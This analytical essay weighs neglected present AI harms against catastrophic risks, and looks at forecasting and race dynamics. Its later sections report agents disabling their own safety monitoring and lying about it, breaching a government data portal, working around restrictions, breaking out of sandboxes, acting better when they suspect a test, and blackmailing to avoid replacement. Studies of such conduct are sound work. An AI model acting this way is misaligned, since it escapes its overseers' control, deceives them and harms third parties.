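Belief in transformative AI probably had little to do with this. The first version was a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that people don't usually associate with transformative AI. Convenience is a better explanation. Chang and colleagues found that 90 per cent of hospitals whose medical records system came from the leading supplier used predictive AI, compared with 50 per cent of the others. A tool that comes with software the hospital already owns is easy to switch on, but testing it takes staff and money.

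### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their dangers differ from those of Epic's program because they often work as their makers intended, by keeping people talking. They can fail badly when a user is in distress.

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched Character.AI in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion little more than a year later. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the chatbots had encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence, or had sent their children sexual content. The company added links to mental health services, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations, and agreed in January 2026 to settle five of the cases, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files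 for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The lawsuits evidently contributed, but the company was also competing with ChatGPT and Gemini, and both founders had gone back to Google. Because the company settled with Garcia, no court decided whether its chatbot had caused her son's death.

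Researchers had warned about this kind of harm before the first lawsuit. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) studied people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika, an earlier companion chatbot. They read nearly 600 Reddit posts written by users between 2017 and 2021, according to Scientific American. Many users said Replika made them less lonely or helped them with an existing illness, but when one user asked whether to self-harm, it replied yes. Because the posts came from people who chose to write them, they cannot show how common such replies were, but they did establish that the problem existed.

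In their Replika paper, Laestadius and colleagues wrote that few studies had looked for harms. Their only funding came from a program at their own university that pays undergraduates to help with research. That same year, the FTX Future Fund was giving millions of dollars to AI safety. The Replika study does not seem to have needed much money, so a lack of funding only partly explains why similar work was scarce. Perhaps few people thought the subject was important.

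The assumption that AI is powerful may have contributed to the Replika harm being overlooked. The Replika conversations took place before sophisticated language models were available to the public, so the harm did not depend on powerful AI. Someone waiting for models to become dangerous would have had no reason to examine a fairly simple chatbot. The assumption also affects which dangers look serious. Strauss and colleagues observe that AI companies' risk reporting concentrates almost entirely on malicious use, such as a criminal writing malware with a chatbot, and ignores ordinary commercial use that could do as much damage. People who expect AI to be very powerful naturally worry about who might get hold of it, but the companies also have a financial reason not to study whether their own products are addictive.

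Strauss and colleagues recommend that researchers use lawsuits as an early warning of which harms to study. Lawsuits are a useful guide, but they give little early warning because they are filed after someone has been hurt. They are also weak evidence of cause. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, stress that case reports and untested allegations do not represent users in general or prove that the chatbot was responsible.

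By August 2026 Diel and colleagues had found 119 articles on the subject, so it is no longer as neglected as it was in 2022. Of these, 36 concerned emotional dependence, 7 concerned delusions, and 32 were general discussions without new data. People who depend heavily on chatbots tend to have more symptoms of mental illness, but unhappy people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress. Some of them would be in distress without ChatGPT. Working out how many would require following the same users over time, and that research still counts as neglected. The companies have the conversations needed for it, but outside researchers mostly do not.

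### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, at least 123 of them children, and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

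American forces were using Maven, an AI system made by Palantir, to help choose targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Its sources, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, blamed old satellite images, other faulty intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises the investigation, adds that the cuts had gutted an office for protecting civilians. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

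The Pentagon could settle some of this but has not published its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators had been interviewing service members since March and, citing CNN, that the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review. For now, there is good documentation of the deaths but not of the part AI played in them.

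Old intelligence can cause such a mistake without AI. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps and databases. AI increases the number of targets a staff of a given size can approve. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Many analysts can work at once, so we can't tell from that figure how long anyone spent on the school. But work that once took people hours now takes much less time, and they may notice less.

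This danger had a long research history, unlike those of companion chatbots. Psychologists call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, working with NASA, put pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false computer warning of an engine fire. Pilots shut down the engine even though their other instruments showed it was fine. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, studied the incidents and concluded that the Patriot crews had trusted the automated system too readily. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer also called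 the danger in Minab familiar.

So the armed forces and a government space agency had paid for the relevant research decades earlier. If the question is whether researchers had studied the risk, Minab fails the test's third condition. If the reports are right, the military neglected to apply what it had learned, and more grants for psychologists would not have helped much.

Confidence in AI also seems to have influenced the response. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its procedures for choosing targets and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could be sensible, since a program can compare thousands of recent images with old records. But if people relied too heavily on one AI system, adding a second could give them another reason not to check for themselves.

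The case also illustrates a limit of studying a model only in the laboratory, since a company can test a model's goals for months and still be unable to find out what a customer did with it. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such cases, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

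### Other candidates

Two more risks that critics often mention pass at least part of the test.

The strongest example of an overlooked risk is the treatment of workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that Kenyans who filtered violent and sexual text for OpenAI had earned less than $2 an hour. That July, some of these moderators petitioned Kenya's parliament for an investigation. Universities and non-profits have interviewed such workers, but developers seldom report anything about them, and nobody outside the supply chain can count them or check their pay. Belief in the power of AI contributes directly to this, because a company that advertises its product as automatic has a reason to hide the people who do some of the work, as in the extreme case of ScaleFactor's accountants.

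The environmental harm from AI is only partly overlooked. Residents of Memphis have complained about pollution from the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, and few developers publish figures for individual models. But the subject as a whole gets plenty of study. In 2024 a US government laboratory estimated that data centres had used 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023 and might use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. Forecasts like this assume that AI will grow rapidly, so in this case the expectation of growth has drawn attention to the harm.

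The other three candidates fail the test. Institutional resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defence against AI risks, is a remedy, not a harm. They may be right that it deserves more money, but the test cannot show that. Dependence on a few suppliers is a real hazard, as when hundreds of hospitals ended up with the same faulty program from Epic. Yet competition authorities are already examining it (Britain's began a review of large AI models in May 2023), and there is little evidence so far of harm from concentration among the companies that make those models.

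Investors would lose money if AI failed to meet expectations, but people who are certain of its power have no reason to prepare for that. The harm is still hypothetical, however, and institutions with large research budgets are watching for it. In October 2025, for example, the Bank of England warned that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown.

### What capability sceptics overlook

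Assuming that AI is weak hides risks too. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature". They argued that anyone who worries about AI working too well must first assume that it works at all, and that the industry can make it carry out any clearly stated goal.

Alignment researchers are concerned that companies cannot reliably make AI do what they ask. A system can be good at hard tasks and bad at following instructions, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were. Their behaviour fits Raji and colleagues' category of engineering failures, under "missing safety features". If AI often malfunctions, that is a reason to take loss of control seriously once the malfunctioning system is capable enough.

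Raji and colleagues also quoted, with approval, the view that the main concerns behind the EU's draft AI law, which included manipulative systems, "border on the fantastical". Two years later, Garcia sued Character.AI. The drafters had in mind techniques that influence people without their knowledge, which is not quite what the families alleged. But emotional manipulation by chatbots is now an ordinary research subject, and five of the general discussions that Diel and colleagues reviewed mention it.

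Some sceptics did recognise the danger. In the 1970s, Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, opposed using such programs to treat mental illness because he thought they understood nothing. Bender's account of language, in which readers imagine a mind behind any fluent text, also explains why people grow attached to chatbots. The harms sceptics overlook are those that increase as the technology improves. Prejudice against speakers of African American English was stronger in larger language models, and an AI that can break into computer networks is more dangerous than one that only appears able to. Someone who is sure that AI translation will never be good enough will expect employers to rehire human translators, and will see little point in studying what happens to those translators if they are not rehired.

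Sceptics' evidence can also go out of date. All 283 of Raji and colleagues' cases date from before ChatGPT. Anyone who judged Epic's program by the Michigan study alone would be wrong about the second version. A hospital that distrusts all such tools might turn down one that could help its patients. Claims that a particular product failed a particular test hold up better, because they do not depend on what AI will be able to do in five years.

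### Harms that nobody can document in time

The first condition of the test for neglect is documented harm, so the test can never favour research on a catastrophe that has not happened. Vinsel's advice to start from known hardships has the same limitation. People who fund work on extinction would reply that irreversible harms deserve study before they occur.

Suppose that studying a risk costs $1 million. If nobody studies a faulty product that does $2 million of damage a year, and people take three years to notice the fault, it will do $6 million of damage. That is wasteful, but the maker can then fix the product. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and leave nobody able to repair the damage, which makes the expected loss $1 billion. A study that removes just 1 per cent of that risk is worth $10 million. If the chance of disaster is one in a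 million, the same study is worth only $10,000, and if it doesn't reduce the risk at all, it is worth nothing. Funders and sceptics disagree about both the chance of disaster and the benefit of early study.

The death of one child is as irreversible as extinction, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it or be protected afterwards. Epic improved its program after doctors criticised it, and Character.AI restricted its younger users after parents sued. Both changes came too late for some people but may have protected others.

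A fair test for harms that have not yet happened would have to replace the first condition with something that doesn't rely on faith. It could require a chain of events whose steps researchers can examine separately, and a reason why waiting would be too late. Research on whether models can hack networks or avoid being shut down meets that standard, since experimenters can try each step in a controlled setting. Warnings that AI will end civilisation fail it if they don't include how or when this would happen.

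This defence justifies studying catastrophes early, but not neglecting present harms. Laestadius and colleagues, a team of a few academics and some undergraduates, found evidence that a companion chatbot was dangerous two years before the first family went to court. The argument that irreversible harms deserve study in advance applies just as well to a product that lonely teenagers are about to use.

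## Are the expectations true, and do they make themselves true?

The value of studying a disaster before it happens depends on how likely the disaster is. A forecaster's motives don't settle that, though people on every side of the AI debate try to judge predictions by who made them. A chief executive who forecasts superintelligence may need investors, a campaigner who forecasts extinction may need donors, and a professor who forecasts disappointment may have a reputation to protect, but any of their forecasts could still be right. Similarly, a vaccine can work even though its maker profits from saying that it does. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief because of where it came from.

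### When the source matters

The source of a belief does matter if people would hold it whatever the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this precise:

odds after hearing a claim = odds before × (chance that the speaker makes the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the speaker makes it if it is false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. A chief executive who is raising money would have a 95 per cent chance of predicting it if it were coming, and a 90 per cent chance if it were not. Hearing that prediction should move the listener from 50 per cent to about 51. An engineer with nothing to sell might have an 80 per cent chance of making the same prediction if it were true and a 20 per cent chance if it were false. Hearing it from the engineer should move the listener from 50 per cent to 80. The chief executive's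 forecast is very weak evidence for AGI, but it is not evidence against it.

Catastrophe-focused critics have the same problem if they count every result in their favour. They can call a model dangerous if it misbehaves in a test and say it is hiding something if it doesn't. The suspicion has some basis. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. But if bad behaviour raises the probability of disaster, good behaviour has to lower it, at least a little. Critics who would raise their estimate after either result should have raised it before the test.

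Sceptics can protect their beliefs too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, accuses them of moving the goalposts and gives chess as an example. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Both predictions were specific enough to test. Kasparov won 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later. Many people then decided that chess needed only brute force and that real intelligence lay elsewhere. That may be the right lesson about chess, but a sceptic who draws it after every defeat can never be proved wrong.

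Some forecasters do change their minds. Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their dates for AGI later during 2025. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

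### The record to December 2026

Claims in mathematics are easier to separate from the interests behind them, because other people can check a proof. Nine outside mathematicians verified OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

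In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under many constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the method takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how short a path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional solid, and this proof passed a check by the program Lean. Both results are correct, although OpenAI had reason to want publicity for them.

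Progress on paid work has been almost as fast. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still falls short on most projects, but anyone who concluded from the 2025 figure that agents could not do paid work was out of date within 13 months.

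These results are strong evidence for the weak form of the capability premise, that AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. The strong form's short timetable also depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the evidence on that is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The report is more credible because a company that sells AI had little to gain from publishing these findings. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google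 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI tested the question directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they can invent one. In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

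It is usually quicker to tell whether a proof is correct than whether a research direction was a good choice. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that people can verify and on open-ended ones. People disagree about whether it will last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

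### Agents that did what nobody asked

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

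Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident that month while testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model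 often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

There is now good evidence that capable agents sometimes do serious things against their instructions, but these incidents do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. The closest thing to an outside judgment of that likelihood is METR's October review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence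 suggested. If METR is right, each more capable model weakens the reassurance, and Anthropic had released two such models by early November.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, read such incidents differently. They think the fear of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a system clever enough to overpower people yet so literal that it never notices when an instruction has become absurd. A chess engine can be literal because its goal is fixed and it only meets legal positions. Plans in the real world keep running into obstacles, and general intelligence consists partly in stepping back to ask whether the plan still makes sense. Language models can't do this, in their view, because they are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the prompt has begun. The break-in at Hugging Face would then show where AI's generality ends.

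(Ken Archer works at Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. By the rule above, that is no reason to reject the argument.)

Archer and Suhendra's account is a reasonable description of the British test, in which the model could label the attack harmful but continued the task. It is weaker as a reason to worry less, because an agent that cannot step back can still do damage before anyone stops it, and Archer and Suhendra accept that AI poses risks. Their account also ties reflection closely to responsibility, but people can reflect carefully on a plan and still do something terrible. A model that learned to question its instructions might therefore become safer, or only harder to control.

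Paul Christiano's rival explanation is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His explanation implies that the problem should get worse as models get better at gaming, while Archer and Suhendra's implies that it should persist for as long as models only extend plots. One recent result fits neither very well. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company may have fixed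 much of the problem. But the newer model was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may be because it behaves better when it suspects a test.

### Risks that might be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge that research could fill. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and better measurements could settle which. Similarly, research may show that the assumptions behind AI catastrophe are false. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, they argue, because it reflects events that have not happened yet, which better measurements cannot settle. They add that nobody can put a sound number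 on the risk of AI catastrophe, because it has neither a set of similar past events, like the accidents car insurers use, nor a precise model, like the rules of poker.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes two objections. The first is that the distinction fails because the risk of nuclear war has no firm number either, which makes AI at most a harder case of the same kind. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Two teams of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

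AI Futures Project's second objection is that setting aside speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. Its example comes from 3 March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan. The other replied that predicting a pandemic required several unproven assumptions and that very bad outcomes are rare. The second camp was wrong, though it followed a rule that usually works. AI Futures Project admits that critics could accuse it of choosing a scare that came true over one that did not, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. It answers that it only wants people to act on their best estimate and not to treat great uncertainty as safety.

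The blogger oliviahelens accepts the distinction but argues that AI is more like war than like an asteroid, because an asteroid has one path, while the danger from AI depends on billions of decisions about how to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly told policymakers to ignore speculative risks, as AI Futures Project concedes, and they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. In their own example, astronomers kept watching an asteroid even though the true risk might have been zero, and soon ruled out an impact. If research can settle whether a risk is real, that is a good reason to fund the research, so calling a risk "speculative" in this sense is closer to recommending that it be studied than to dismissing it.

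### Talk of a race

A false expectation can become true because people act on it. Many researchers worry that this could happen with the belief that the United States and China are racing to build AGI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They warned that companies and governments might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might grow.

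A simple model shows when talk alone could do this. Each of two countries chooses to develop AI carefully or to race, and the numbers are how good the result is for the first country:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country is careful | 4 | 0 |
| First country races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the first country's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. Being careful is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Being careful is better only if p is below one-third. So a campaign that raises the estimate from 20 to 40 per cent is enough to make the first country race, even if the rival had not planned to race. The rival sees this, does the same calculation and races too.

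The result depends on valuing a win against a careful rival at 3. Suppose officials instead value it at 5, because they believe that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world for good. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so claims about the rival make no difference. The strong form of the capability premise can therefore start a race without any false belief about China.

Both beliefs have circulated in Washington. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) repeats this account from the *New Yorker* and adds that one official later concluded Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like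 program" to acquire AGI, as Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* reported. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to stay ahead in the race to AGI. Under President Trump some officials doubt that AGI is close, but the language of a race has survived and is now used to argue for looser regulation.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and the government concentrates on getting businesses to use AI. They say the race is between American companies. According to Transformer, China's main national plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, as a state project would require. These two accounts are not independent,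 since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. They are also compatible with a good deal of competition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones.

One anecdote suggests that talk of an AI race may have begun to come true. When the US government published an AI plan in July 2025 that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A self-fulfilling belief would work this way, but the evidence is a single remark, and China's planning agency was still promising faster AI legislation in November 2026. An article in Lawfare describes another way that racing can defeat its purpose. AI knowledge leaks, and competitors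 quickly copy advances, so a country that speeds up its own progress may also speed up its rivals' progress.

The Cold War missile race is a clearer precedent. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States still built about a thousand, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had more than the United States. The Cuban missile crisis also gave Soviet leaders a reason to build missiles, so the American warnings were at most part of the cause.

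### Teaching models what to expect

The second way that expectations of AI might fulfil themselves has no parallel in earlier technologies. Language models learn by predicting text, including science fiction about murderous computers, research papers on deceptive AI and forecasts of doom. A model that has learned how AIs behave in such writing, and is then told it is an AI, may behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

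Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the data. The other two got ordinary text plus artificial articles, stories and papers about AIs, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs misbehaved in the artificial text given to one model and behaved well in the text given to the other.

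They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model must design its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

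| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations that the documents did not cover. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, adding 6 points on familiar situations and nothing on unfamiliar ones. A score of 51 per cent does not suggest a firm preference for bad behaviour, since guessing would give 50. The drop from removing the text is also hard to interpret, because the filter removed both calm and frightening discussion of AI.

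Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one given ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model given extra stories of misbehaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps clear examples of bad conduct are easier to train away. In some other versions, where the bad examples came late in training, the harm lasted. The models were small, and each was trained only once because of the cost.

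OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained copies of the model on 230,000 of the same documents, either good or bad, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not on safety. On questions like the original ones, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the two copies scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the differences disappeared. OpenAI tried only one collection of documents at one stage of training, so other versions might work better.

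Anthropic found a larger effect in its own models. In 2025, some Claude models resorted to blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In an unfamiliar situation, the model apparently treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories, which it had probably learned from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories of AIs behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

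Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on that test, The Next Web (2026) reported in May. Haiku 4.5's score is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic had trained it and one other model on scenarios similar to the test. Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police two months later. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can fix the symptom without fixing the cause. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes the more basic objection that safety work builds the kind of agent safety researchers fear.

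This gives critics little reason to keep quiet. The frightening text already exists in enormous quantities, much of it fiction, so one person's silence would hardly change the total. Developers choose their models' training data, and adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Researchers have begun to treat the effect as a subject in its own right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes work on how training data affects a model's behaviour.

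### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, as when a town warned of floods builds a wall. After a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It now runs frontier training with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. If agents cause less trouble in 2027, people who predicted more will look like alarmists, even though the companies acted partly on fears that such people had spread.

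A failed prediction of disaster is hard to score because catastrophe-focused critics can say that the warning worked, while sceptics can say that there was nothing to prevent. Comparing those who prepared with those who did not sometimes helps. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that old software would misread the new date, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, but countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. This suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary, though some of those countries used software that others had already repaired. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be to compare laboratories that cut off internet access during training with laboratories that did not.
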